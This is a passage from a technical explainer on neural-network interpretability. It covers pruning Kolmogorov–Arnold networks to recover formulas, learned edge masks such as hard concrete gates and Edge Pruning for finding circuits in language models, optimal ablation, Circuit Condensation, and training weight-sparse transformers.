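At 0.001, one hidden node holds $u$ and the other holds about $-u$. The output can then be any sum $g(u)+h(-u)$ that equals $e^u$. A reader would see six edges and might look for two mechanisms when there is only one. Plotting the two nodes against each other would show that they carry the same information.

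Here the right penalty strength $\lambda$ is obvious because the function is already known. When the function is unknown, the user has to look for duplicates in the network or raise $\lambda$ until the test error starts to climb. The number of grid intervals also matters, because with too few, a single curve isn't flexible enough and the network combines several edges where one should be enough.

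### A small graph can still need interpreting

On $f(x,y)=xy$, pruning leaves two hidden nodes and six edges. Liu and colleagues' network combined $(x+y)^2$ with $x^2+y^2$, while the one in *KAN 2.0* combined $(x+y)^2$ with $(x-y)^2$.

Both graphs are correct, but a reader sees only straight lines and parabolas and has to work out that they add up to a product. *KAN 2.0* concedes that this is far from obvious and introduces a multiplication node, which multiplies two incoming values instead of adding them. A KAN with such nodes, trained on the same data, used one of them, and all its curves were straight lines. The graph became readable because the network could multiply directly, and stronger pruning would not have achieved this.

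The known structure was easier to see in other functions. For $x/y$ with positive inputs, pruning left one hidden node that computes $\exp(\log x-\log y)$. For the distance formula $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2}$, it reduced a 4-3-3-1 network to 4-2-1-1, which is the graph one would draw by hand.

Pruning doesn't always find the smallest graph, though. The pruned KAN for relativistic velocity addition kept two hidden nodes, but the identity

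$$\frac{a+b}{1+ab}=\tanh(\operatorname{artanh}a+\operatorname{artanh}b)$$

shows that one is enough.

### The knot-theory test

Knot theory is a harder test because the data don't come from a simple formula. A knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however the loop bends. In 2021, a team that included DeepMind researchers trained a network of about 300,000 parameters to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others, with 78% test accuracy. Using attribution methods, which estimate how much each input drives a prediction, the team identified three important inputs: the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$, and the longitudinal translation, $\ell$. This led the team to a new theorem.

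Liu and colleagues trained a KAN with 17 inputs, one hidden node and 14 outputs, one for each possible signature. It had about 200 parameters and reached 81.6% accuracy. When they drew the network with its weaker edges faded, the same three inputs stood out. A new KAN trained on those three inputs alone reached 78.2%.

The result confirms that a sparse graph can identify the same inputs as a separate attribution method applied to a far larger network. But Liu and colleagues knew the earlier answer, so this was not a blind test. The most important input also differed: the DeepMind team found $\mu_i$, while the KAN relied mostly on $\mu_r$. In a follow-up test, $\mu_r$ alone gave 65.0% accuracy and $\mu_i$ alone gave 43.8%.

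The fall from 81.6% to 78.2% might suggest that the other 14 inputs carry some information about the signature. Another result makes this unlikely to be the main reason. A KAN with the same three inputs and two hidden nodes, converted to a formula, reached 84.0%. The single hidden node was probably the bottleneck. The formula that mathematicians had found is

$$\frac{\ell\mu_r}{\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2}$$

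and it reaches 83.1%. One hidden node holds a sum of separate curves, one per input, and no such sum can determine this ratio. The first KAN therefore found the right inputs without being able to represent the known relationship between them.

The larger KAN did not produce that relationship in a readable form either. Its formula, which reached 84.0% accuracy, is a long expression of nested sines, tangents and exponentials. Liu and colleagues got something close to the mathematicians' formula only after assuming that the answer was a ratio of two polynomials. Another of their formulas left out $\mu_i$ and still reached 77.8%, so even the list of necessary inputs depends on how much accuracy the user wants.

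### Two random seeds, two graphs

A random seed fixes the starting values of a network, and often the split or order of the data as well. *KAN 2.0* shows how much it can matter with the formula for relativistic mass:

$$m=\frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

The network received the rest mass $m_0$, the speed $v$, the speed of light $c$, and two quantities physicists often use, $\beta=v/c$ and $\gamma=1/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$. The simplest answer is $m=m_0\gamma$, which needs two edges. With one seed, the network learned this formula and had a loss of about $10^{-6}$. With another seed, it kept a third edge, from $\beta$, and had a loss of about $10^{-4}$.

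To choose between the two inputs, the user can cut one edge and retrain, then return to the saved network and do the same with the other edge. The test error was $6.5\times10^{-4}$ without $\gamma$ and $2.0\times10^{-6}$ without $\beta$, which favours keeping $\gamma$.

*KAN 2.0* attributes the extra edge to the approximation $\gamma\approx1+\beta^2/2$ at low speeds. But the edge from $\beta$ carries a flexible curve, which could in principle equal $1/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$ exactly, so the graphs with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can describe the same law. The gap in error shows which graph a spline fits more easily. The network needs only a straight line if it starts from $\gamma$, but needs a curve that rises steeply near the speed of light if it starts from $\beta$.

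### Why several sparse graphs fit the same data

Some graphs, like the two for $xy$, are algebraically equivalent. They give the same output for every input, so more data can't distinguish them, and the user has to choose the one that is easier to read.

Other graphs agree only where there are data. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the functions $\cos x$, $1-x^2/2$ and $\exp(-x^2/2)$ differ by less than 0.01, but at $x=2$ their values are −0.42, −1 and 0.14. A few measurements at larger values of $x$ would show which function is right, while more training runs on the old data might not. When *KAN 2.0* analysed a simulated pendulum, whose potential energy follows a cosine, the software ranked both the cosine and the parabola at the top of its suggestions.

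Repeated runs can show which edges have substitutes. An edge that survives in nearly every accurate run is probably necessary for that kind of network. If one edge survives in some runs and another survives in the rest, the two probably carry similar information. This comparison should leave out runs that fit poorly. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) trained a KAN with 468 seeds and found that its validation error varied far more than an ordinary network's, with some very bad outliers. Agreement between seeds isn't proof, since every run uses the same data and the same penalty.

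Sometimes the graphs differ because the data contain several true relationships. *KAN 2.0* trained networks to find quantities that stay constant as a two-dimensional oscillator moves. Three random seeds gave three different correct answers, which were the energy in each of the two directions and the angular momentum. Liu and colleagues trained 200 networks to find any relationship among 18 knot invariants. The results fell into three groups, each corresponding to a relationship mathematicians already knew.

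### The right graph with the wrong formula

Even if pruning finds the right edges, converting their curves into formulas can fail. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) studies this step on ten physics formulas. The standard method fits each curve separately and picks the best match from a library of functions. Several functions often fit a curve almost equally well, so a small change in training can change which one is picked. A wrong choice on one edge distorts the values that later edges receive.

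Their alternative starts with the most important edge and tries 25 candidate functions on it, briefly retraining the whole network each time, then keeps the one with the lowest overall error. On the relativistic-mass formula, this cut the average error over three seeds from 0.061 to 0.0026. On the formula for kinetic energy in three dimensions, the error was 1,310 ± 2,210 with the standard method and 0.74 ± 0.39 with the alternative. The standard method's spread is so large that one bad run probably accounts for nearly all of the error.

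They also varied the width, the penalty strength and the number of pruning rounds. Versions of the new method had the lowest median error on seven of the ten formulas. On the other three, the lowest error came from matching curves separately in a network that used a different type of curve. These figures measure prediction error, which can be low even when the recovered formula is wrong.

Liu and colleagues had the same difficulty with simulated data on whether electrons in a material spread out or stay trapped. In one model, the true boundary is $\alpha E+2s-2=0$, where $E$ is the energy and $\alpha$ and $s$ describe the material. The KAN's formula, after rescaling and dropping the terms that Liu and colleagues considered negligible, is about $0.93\alpha E+2s-2.41=0$. It has the right form, but its constant is 20% too large, though the dropped terms partly offset this. The user had also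 restricted the software to linear and quadratic curves. For a second model, the automatically generated formula classified 97.1% of cases correctly, compared with 98.6% for the true formula, but it was far too complicated to interpret.

### Recovering hidden relationships in the carbon cycle

*Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a sparse KAN can find how quantities scientists can't measure depend on ones they can. The KAN uses measurements such as temperature, rainfall and clay content to predict hidden parameters such as the rate at which carbon moves through soil. A fixed scientific model then calculates the amount of carbon in 140 soil pools from those parameters. Training compares only the predicted and observed carbon, so it doesn't use the true parameters.

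The penalties are L1 and entropy, both computed from a version of the backward importance score, plus a smoothness penalty that discourages jagged curves.

For the test, Fan and colleagues used 10 measurements from 1,018 sites in the United States and invented the relationships themselves. Of the 40 possible links between the measurements and four hidden parameters, they made 20% real and gave each a random shape, such as a logarithm or a parabola. They ran the scientific model to generate the carbon data, then trained each method on five different splits of the sites. $R^2$ is the share of variation that the predictions explain. The last column measures how far each input's estimated importance is from the truth, with zero as a perfect score:

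| What predicts the hidden parameters | $R^2$, soil carbon | $R^2$, hidden parameters | Distance from true importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse KAN (ScIReN) | 0.999 | 0.989 ± 0.019 | 0.080 ± 0.042 |
| Ordinary network | 0.995 | 0.721 ± 0.226 | 1.082 ± 0.258 |
| Linear model | 0.979 | 0.087 ± 1.014 | 1.727 ± 0.322 |

The ordinary network predicted soil carbon almost as well as the KAN but got many of the relationships wrong, so accurate predictions did not guarantee the right structure.

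A simpler test, on the carbon dioxide that ecosystems give off, shows how this can happen. Respiration equals a base rate times $Q^{(t-15)/10}$, where $t$ is the temperature and the true $Q$ is 1.5. If training settles on $Q=1.2$, the model can compensate by multiplying the base rate by $1.25^{(t-15)/10}$. The predictions stay the same, but the base rate now appears to depend on temperature. A sparsity penalty favours $Q=1.5$, because the model then needs no edge from temperature to the base rate.

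In a harder version of this test, Fan and colleagues removed one penalty at a time. Without the entropy term, $R^2$ barely changed for respiration (0.961 against 0.962) but fell from 0.999 to 0.875 for the hidden base rate, and the distance from the true importance rose from 0.15 to 0.61. Removing L1 raised the distance only to 0.20. They reported no spread for these figures, but the rise in distance from removing the entropy term is about ten times the spread between seeds in their main experiment, while the rise from removing L1 is about equal to it.

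The carbon test suits ScIReN because the invented relationships are sums of one-variable functions, which is what a KAN with one layer of edges computes, and because Fan and colleagues used the same scientific model to generate the data and to interpret them. On real carbon measurements, ScIReN's $R^2$ was 0.58, close to the ordinary network's 0.59. Nobody knows the true relationships there, so the researchers could only check that the learned ones agree with established ecology. They also found the KAN somewhat sensitive to its starting values and settings.

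### How far the results carry over to large models

All these tests use small networks, and most use functions that a few edges can represent. Liu and colleagues list the small scale of their examples as the main limitation of their work. They did train KANs on handwritten digits, where one with 100 hidden nodes reached 98.2% accuracy, against 97.9% for an ordinary network of the same shape. But that KAN had 79,400 curves and took 436 seconds to train, compared with 8 seconds for the ordinary network, and they did not report a readable graph of it.

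A language model also differs from a small test function in ways that more computing power wouldn't fix. Nobody knows whether a short description of its behaviour exists, and its nodes often respond to several unrelated features, so even the correct edges may be hard to interpret. No formula would bring the error to zero and so confirm the result. The tests on small functions therefore show that penalties and pruning can find a simple structure when there is one, but not how often a large model has one. For transformers, the closest equivalent to these tests is to compile a known program into the weights, which gives researchers a known circuit to look for.

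## How are edge masks learned to isolate one behaviour?

Compiling a known program into a transformer gives researchers a circuit to look for, but they can't find it by trying every mask. A network with $n$ edges has $2^n$ masks, which is already 32,768 for 15 edges. Instead, they train the mask by giving each edge a gate, a number that multiplies whatever the edge carries, and using gradient descent to adjust all the gates together.

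### A penalty on the number of edges

The L0 penalty counts the open gates:

$$\text{total loss}=\text{prediction loss}+\beta\sum_jz_j,\qquad z_j\in\{0,1\}$$

Each open gate adds a penalty of $\beta$, regardless of the edge's size. In the earlier example, where the prediction loss is $\tfrac12(w-0.8)^2$, removing the weight raises that loss by 0.32. This is more than the penalty at $\beta=0.1$, so the weight is kept at its full value of 0.8. Keeping a weight whose best value is 0.2 would lower the prediction loss by only 0.02, so it is removed.

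Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of nonzero weights. Moving a weight from 0.5 to 0.49 leaves the count unchanged, so the slope of the penalty is zero wherever the weight is nonzero, and at zero the count jumps. One way round this is to make each gate random and train the probability $\pi$ that it is open. For the weight of 0.8, the average total loss is then $0.32(1-\pi)+\beta\pi$, with slope $\beta-0.32$. At $\beta=0.1$ the slope is negative, so training raises $\pi$ towards 1. But nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, and sampling a gate as 0 or 1 doesn't show how the loss would change with a slightly different $\pi$.

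Christos Louizos and two colleagues published a solution in 2018, the hard concrete gate. Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, set it out as follows. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and compute

$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\alpha}{\tau}\right),\qquad z=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;1.2s-0.1)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $\alpha$, while $\tau$ is fixed, usually at 2/3. The value $s$ always lies strictly between 0 and 1, but stretching it to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clipping it to the range from 0 to 1 makes many draws of $z$ exactly 0 or exactly 1. For a given $u$, the gate $z$ is an ordinary function of $\alpha$, so the prediction loss has a usable slope whenever $z$ lands between 0 and 1.

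The chance that the gate is above zero has a simple formula:

$$P(z>0)=\sigma\!\left(\alpha-\tau\log\frac{0.1}{1.1}\right)\approx\sigma(\alpha+1.6)$$

The sum of these chances over all gates is the expected number of kept edges. This sum changes smoothly with $\alpha$, so it replaces the count in the loss.

| $\alpha$ | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 | Contribution to expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
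| −3 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1% | 19% | 80% | 0.99 |

A network with these three gates has an expected count of about 2.02.

After training, the 2018 recipe removes the randomness by setting each gate to $1.2\,\sigma(\alpha)-0.1$, clipped as before. This can leave a gate partly open. At $\alpha=1$, for example, the edge would run at 78% of its strength. Getting a graph with definite edges therefore requires rounding each gate to 0 or 1.

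### Gates that set the size of a KAN

Bagrow and Bongard put a gate on every edge function of a KAN and trained the gates and the functions together, so the network shrinks during training instead of afterwards. They started with more layers than necessary and connected each layer to all the later ones. If the gates in the middle close, the remaining edges skip those layers and the network becomes shallower.

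They tried this on ten formulas from a standard benchmark, starting each network with more than 100 functions. With the stronger of two penalties, the networks for all eight one-input formulas each shrank to a single function from input to output, with almost no error. This is the smallest possible KAN, but it doesn't reveal the formula, because one flexible curve can fit any smooth function of one variable, including $\sin(x^2)\cos(x)-1$. Without connections that skip layers, the same penalty left four functions in the network for that formula, and they explained only 0.3% of the variation.

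On concrete strength data, the gated network kept 64 functions and had a typical error of 4.25 megapascals, compared with 5.04 for an ordinary KAN with 351 functions. With a penalty ten times stronger, it kept seven functions and its error rose to 6.79.

The rounding rule also affects these counts. Bagrow and Bongard keep an edge if the formula for $P(z>0)$ gives more than one half, which happens when $\alpha$ is above −1.6. At $\alpha=-1$, the median gate value during training is only 0.12, but rounding restores the edge to full strength. In a simulated ecosystem, half of the 54 functions disappeared even with no penalty, which Bagrow and Bongard attribute to the gating. But the gates in that experiment started at $\alpha=-2$, below the cutoff, so some may have counted as closed because training never moved them.

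### Edge Pruning

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues used hard concrete gates to find circuits in language models. Their method, Edge Pruning, freezes the model's weights, so training can only choose among paths that the model already has. Each edge between components gets its own gate. An attention head has separate gates for its query, key and value inputs, because the query and key determine which positions the head attends to, while the value determines what it copies from them.

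The user supplies pairs of sentences. A clean sentence might be "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Anna". The corrupted sentence has the same form but different names. The program runs the full model on the corrupted sentence and stores the output $\tilde y_j$ of every component. On the clean sentence, component $i$ then computes

$$y_i=f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i}\big[z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big]\Big)$$

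where the sum includes the initial token list $y_0$. An open gate passes the clean output and a closed one passes the corrupted output, which is interchange ablation. A gate at 0.5 passes the average of the two, so gradient descent can move between the extremes. Because every component now receives a different mixture, the components can no longer share one running total. The program has to store all earlier outputs and add them up afresh for each component, which takes extra memory.

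The main part of the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the full model, $p$, and those of the circuit, $q$:

$$D=\sum_{\text{tokens}}p\log\frac pq$$

It is zero when the two agree exactly. The target is the model's own output, so a good circuit has to reproduce the model's mistakes as well.

The other part controls sparsity. With a fixed $\beta$, the user can't tell in advance how many edges will survive, so Edge Pruning uses a target $t$ for the share of edges removed. If the current share is $s$, the extra term is

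$$\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2$$

This is called a Lagrangian term. While $s$ is below $t$, training increases $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, so the pressure to close gates keeps growing. For GPT-2 Small, the target rises steadily from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Runs tend to settle slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend a final target above 1, which no network can reach.

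Edge gates alone often left too many edges, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a gate for each node. An edge is open only if its own gate and its sender's gate are both open, so closing a node's gate removes all of that node's outgoing edges. At the end, the program takes the average gate value as the share of gates to keep and searches for the cutoff that leaves that share. The cutoff is usually between 0.2 and 0.8.

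### What Edge Pruning found

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the method on three behaviours in GPT-2 Small: completing sentences like the one about Anna and Tom (indirect object identification, or IOI), choosing a later year, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. They tested the circuits on new examples, whereas earlier studies had used the same examples to find circuits and to test them. The next table compares circuits for IOI that keep 3.4% of the edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge, while ACDC tests the edges one by one.

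| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

If the model were certain of one name and the circuit split its probability evenly between the two, the divergence would be log 2, or 0.69. The ACDC circuit's divergence was higher than that, so it did worse than an even guess between the names. Edge Pruning matched an ACDC circuit that keeps 3.2% of the edges while keeping only 1.2%, or about 400. The methods were closer on the simpler tasks.

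Four hundred edges are still too many to draw. Bhaskar and colleagues drew a smaller circuit of about 70 edges for the pronoun task, but its accuracy was only 55%.

Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the circuits of two such programs, one that computes what fraction of the symbols so far are an "x" and one that reverses a list. This doesn't show that the method would do as well on GPT-2, because a compiled model contains only its program, whereas GPT-2's edges also serve thousands of other behaviours. The pruning settings for the list-reversing program also needed some tuning, since it was easy to prune too little or too much. A user who doesn't know the true circuit would find it harder to tell when the settings are right.

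In GPT-2, learning the masks from different random starting points produced different circuits. The circuits from twelve runs were nearly equal in size and faithfulness, but the Jaccard index for the edges of two runs was typically only 0.5 to 0.7, which means that two circuits of equal size shared about 67% to 82% of their edges.

The largest model they tried was CodeLlama-13B, with 13 billion parameters and 3.9 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True", either after an instruction or after three worked examples:

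| | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

The overlap suggests that the model evaluates expressions in much the same way with either kind of prompt. But the circuits match the model less closely than their accuracy suggests. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about one example in ten, even with the kind of prompt used to find it.

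Each run took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs, and the resulting circuit was still too large to explain. Bhaskar and colleagues conjecture that two attention heads work together, with one attending from "and" or "or" to the token before it, and the other attending from the second operand back to the operator and using the first head's output. They also warn that a circuit can match a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them. Learned masks can follow rules that the model does not use.

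### Later searches

These results from 2024 are no longer the state of the art. In the same year, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replaced the hard concrete distribution with a simpler one. Their argument starts from an identity. If $L(z)$ is the loss with one gate at $z$ and the other gates fixed, then

$$L(1)-L(0)=\int_0^1L'(z)\,dz$$

So the slope at a uniformly random gate value equals, on average, the effect of ablating the edge. This detects edges that gradient scores missed, such as the large weight inside a $\tanh$. The slope of $\tanh(10z)$ is almost zero at $z=1$, but its average between 0 and 1 is almost 1.

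In Li and Janson's method, uniform gradient sampling, each gate is usually 0 or 1 and only sometimes a random value in between. Sampling many gates at once introduces some error, because each gate's slope then depends on other gates that are partly open. On IOI, the method still found a circuit of 385 edges, 52% fewer than the smallest comparable ACDC circuit. It also left almost no gates at intermediate values, whereas many hard concrete gates were still near the middle of their range after 10,000 batches. Li and Janson's own version of hard concrete gates did no worse than Edge Pruning, so Edge Pruning's extra details don't seem essential.

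In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) used Edge Pruning to study a small transformer trained on several number sequences cut into labelled pieces and shuffled together. When a sequence resumes, the model needs the label to predict the first value, but it can predict the second from the first. They found completely separate circuits for the two predictions. The model also learned to predict the second value earlier in training than the first, which supports the idea of two mechanisms.

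Work on vision transformers has since looked for circuits specific to single image classes. Gradient scores have also improved. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) notes that EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, generally does best on a 2025 benchmark for locating circuits. The paper also cites several studies that found different circuits for the same behaviour after changing the data, the ablation rule or the way of scoring edges.

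### Few busy nodes or many quiet ones

Li and Janson's main proposal is optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with whichever constant gives the lowest loss. Training finds this constant together with the mask. Replacing the output with one from another sentence also removes information, but it may insert false information. Suppose a model must choose between two labels and relies entirely on one component. Without that component, it should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If it receives the component's value from the opposite case, it gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, optimal ablation gave a loss 32% lower than ablation with paired sentences.

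Training the constants could in theory teach the model the task, so Li and Janson also trained constants for random circuits. The random circuits' loss stayed at 2.72, compared with 0.18 for the learned circuit.

Their penalty on the mask has a term for nodes as well as edges. If node $A$ has $n_A$ possible edges and the circuit keeps $k_A$ of them, while $K$ is the total number kept, the penalty is

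$$\lambda K+\gamma\lambda\sum_A\frac{n_A}2\tanh\!\left(\frac{2k_A}{n_A}\right)$$

The tanh curve is steep at first and then flattens, so a node's first edges add the most to the second term. One more edge at node $A$ adds about $\gamma\lambda\,\text{sech}^2(2k_A/n_A)$. With $\gamma=0.5$ and 100 possible edges, that is $0.50\lambda$ for a node that keeps two edges, $0.21\lambda$ for one that keeps 50 and $0.04\lambda$ for one that keeps nearly all of them. A node that keeps few edges therefore tends to lose those too and drop out of the circuit.

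The penalty mildly favours circuits whose edges start from fewer nodes. For example, if every node has 20 possible edges and we count only the sending nodes, a circuit of 20 edges has a penalty of $27.6\lambda$ when the edges start from two nodes with ten each, and $29.9\lambda$ when they start from ten nodes with two each.

A circuit with fewer nodes isn't necessarily easier to read. Li and Janson found little guidance on this in earlier work, and concede that a circuit with more nodes but fewer connections per node may be easier, since each node has fewer relationships to explain. For example, a node with eight on-off inputs has 256 input combinations to consider, while four nodes with two inputs each have 16 in total. But each extra node must also be interpreted, which can be harder than explaining the relationships if single nodes respond to several unrelated features. Li and Janson prefer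 fewer nodes because they hope to explain whole models by combining many circuits, and circuits with fewer nodes should interact less. They didn't test which kind of circuit people understand better.

### Changing the model to shrink its circuit

Every circuit search so far leaves the weights unchanged. Circuit Condensation, which Senthil Kumar published in August 2026, trains the model so that one behaviour fits into a smaller circuit. The original weights stay fixed, but a low-rank adapter adds a correction to each weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so the adapter has 1% to 2% as many parameters as the model.

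Each round works as follows:

1. Score the remaining edges with EAP-IG and close the lowest-scoring 30%.
2. Train the adapter for up to 500 steps, so that the model's output through the remaining edges matches the original model's output.
3. Keep the cut if accuracy on the behaviour has dropped by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts other text, has risen by no more than 5%.
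4. Otherwise, restore the previous state and try a cut half as large, down to 5%.

Senthil Kumar ran this on eight models with up to 4 billion parameters and on four behaviours: IOI, matching a verb to its subject, continuing a repeated pattern (induction) and filling in argument names in Python documentation. The condensed circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unchanged model in 30 of the 32 combinations, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The last column of the table shows how many of the smallest circuits were minimal, meaning that no subset of their edges was accurate enough:

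| Behaviour | Average reduction | Median edges | Median nodes | Minimal circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 17.7 times | 38 | 28 | 2 of 7 |
| Induction | 18.2 times | 98 | 58 | 6 of 6 |
| Verb agreement | 5.1 times | 234 | 62 | none small enough to test |
| Python arguments | 2.7 times | 497 | 150 | 3 of 6 |

The adapter accounts for most of the reduction in circuit size. Without the adapter, the same rounds of cutting gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 combinations, by a factor of 7.4 on average. Ordinary finetuning on the task followed by an EAP-IG search gave circuits 4.7 times as large as the condensed ones.

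The comparison with unchanged models doesn't include Edge Pruning or any other learned mask, so the factor of 8.1 may be smaller against those methods. Senthil Kumar trained L0 gates and an adapter together, which produced a valid circuit in only 12 of 32 combinations, but five of those circuits were smaller than the condensed ones. For IOI in GPT-2, the gates kept 5 edges, while condensation kept 58. The test covered only 5 to 16 settings per combination, so better-tuned gates might do better.

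The edge counts also aren't comparable with those of Edge Pruning, because Senthil Kumar treats all the heads in a layer as one receiver. This gives GPT-2 Small 2,041 edges instead of 32,000.

Senthil Kumar tested whether circuits were minimal by trying every subset of edges in each of the 19 circuits that had at most 13 edges. Eleven were minimal, seven had one to three unnecessary edges, and the last had 12 edges when 3 were enough. At least 15 of the 19 came from Google's two Gemma models, whose circuits were unusually small, so the result is weak evidence about the other models. Small circuits also make it practical to ablate every pair of edges. All the circuits tested this way, even those with three edges, contained pairs whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects.

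### Whether a condensed circuit explains the original model

A condensed circuit describes the model with its adapter rather than the original model. The adapter doesn't solve the task alone, since accuracy falls to chance or below when every edge is closed. But it does make the model worse at other tasks. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9%, and accuracy on a test of predicting the last word of a passage fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

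The circuits and the original models chose the same answer on a median of 96.5% of new examples. For IOI in GPT-2, the circuit's divergence from the original model was 0.056, compared with 0.50 for an equally accurate circuit from the unchanged model. However, the adapter is trained to produce this agreement, and a different computation could produce the same outputs.

Senthil Kumar also checked whether the surviving edges mattered in the original model. The circuit that EAP-IG selects in that model contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% expected by chance. The method itself produces some of this overlap, because condensation starts from the original model and uses the same score. The edges could also carry different information after the weights change.

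Predicting the original model's errors is a less circular test. Senthil Kumar ranked examples by how strongly the circuit preferred the right answer, then calculated how often an example the original model got wrong ranked below one it got right. Guessing would give 50%. The median was 89% for condensed circuits and 65% for circuits of the same size from the unchanged model, but circuits from the unchanged model reached 98% at their full size. So a condensed circuit predicts errors better if a reader can only handle a few edges, but the larger circuit is more accurate. Only 11 combinations had enough errors and a suitable format for this test, and none of them involved IOI.

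The IOI circuits in GPT-2 can be examined more closely because earlier researchers had worked out the roles of 26 attention heads by hand. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, including 17 of those 26. The equally accurate circuit from the unchanged model has 61 heads, including 25 of the 26. Condensation therefore removes many heads with no known role, but the condensed circuit also lacks nine of the 26. Three of those nine are backup heads, which take over when the main ones fail, so someone who studied only the condensed circuit would underestimate how hard the behaviour is to disable.

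In the published explanation, some heads signal which name to avoid and later heads copy the other name. Senthil Kumar replaced the signal with one from another sentence and checked whether the answer changed as the explanation predicts. It did in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in the circuit from the unchanged model and 64.5% in GPT-2 itself. The difference in circuit size may explain some of the gap between the two circuits. GPT-2 follows the published explanation less closely than the condensed circuit does, probably because it has other routes to the answer. Bhaskar and colleagues advise checking any finding from a circuit on the full model, where this intervention fails about a third of the time.

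## What changes when most weights are held at zero during training?

A circuit search can only choose among the edges that training produced, and training may have spread one computation over thousands of them. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead train language models with nearly all the weights held at zero, so that each node has only a few edges. They released the work in November 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

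### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are small transformers similar to GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels, per token. Their training text is Python code written by larger language models.

Each training step begins with an ordinary gradient step that changes all the weights. The program then keeps the largest entries of each weight matrix by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. It keeps the same share of entries in every matrix, and that share can be as low as 1 in 1,000. This is magnitude pruning repeated at every step, so the remaining weights keep adjusting to the absence of the others.

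A weight held at zero can become nonzero again, because the program still computes a gradient for it. Suppose a matrix may keep only two nonzero weights, currently 0.5 and 0.02. If the next step leaves those two unchanged and moves a third weight from 0 to 0.03, the third weight replaces the 0.02 weight, which is set to zero.

The models start dense, and the share of nonzero weights usually falls to its target over the first half of training. The program is designed to leave every neuron at least four nonzero weights, since neurons that lose their connections tend to go dead. Gao and colleagues also tried hard concrete gates, which gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

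One part of the model stays dense, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current token alone. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Gao and colleagues include it because its meaning is obvious and because the sparse weights would otherwise have to encode which tokens often follow each other.

### From a sparse model to a circuit

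Even a sparse model has too many edges to read at once, so Gao and colleagues look for circuits for 20 simple tasks. In each task, the model chooses between two ways to continue some Python code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable is a set, or with `+=` if it is a string.

The nodes are much smaller than those in Edge Pruning. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. Each node has a trainable number $\tau$ between −1 and 1, and the circuit keeps the node if $\tau$ is positive. The program fixes every other node at its average value over the training text. It adjusts the $\tau$ values to minimise

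$$\text{task loss}+c\times\text{number of nodes kept}$$

where $c$ sets the pressure towards small circuits. The switch from off to on has no usable slope, so the program substitutes the slope of a sigmoid when it computes gradients. Afterwards it searches for the number of nodes that just reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. It also rescales and shifts the circuit's output scores, a step that Gao and colleagues aren't sure is justified.

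Gao and colleagues summarise the edge counts for the 20 tasks with the geometric mean, which keeps one very large circuit from dominating the result.

At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuits were sufficient, since the task loss stayed at its target with every node outside the circuit ablated. They were also necessary, because ablating only the circuit's few nodes made the model far worse at the task.

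Part of the 16-fold gap comes from how edges are counted. The masks remove whole nodes, not individual edges, so if ten channels and ten neurons that read from them survive in a dense model, all 100 edges between them count. In a sparse model, most of those 100 weights are zero. A dense circuit can therefore have many more edges than a sparse one with the same number of nodes.

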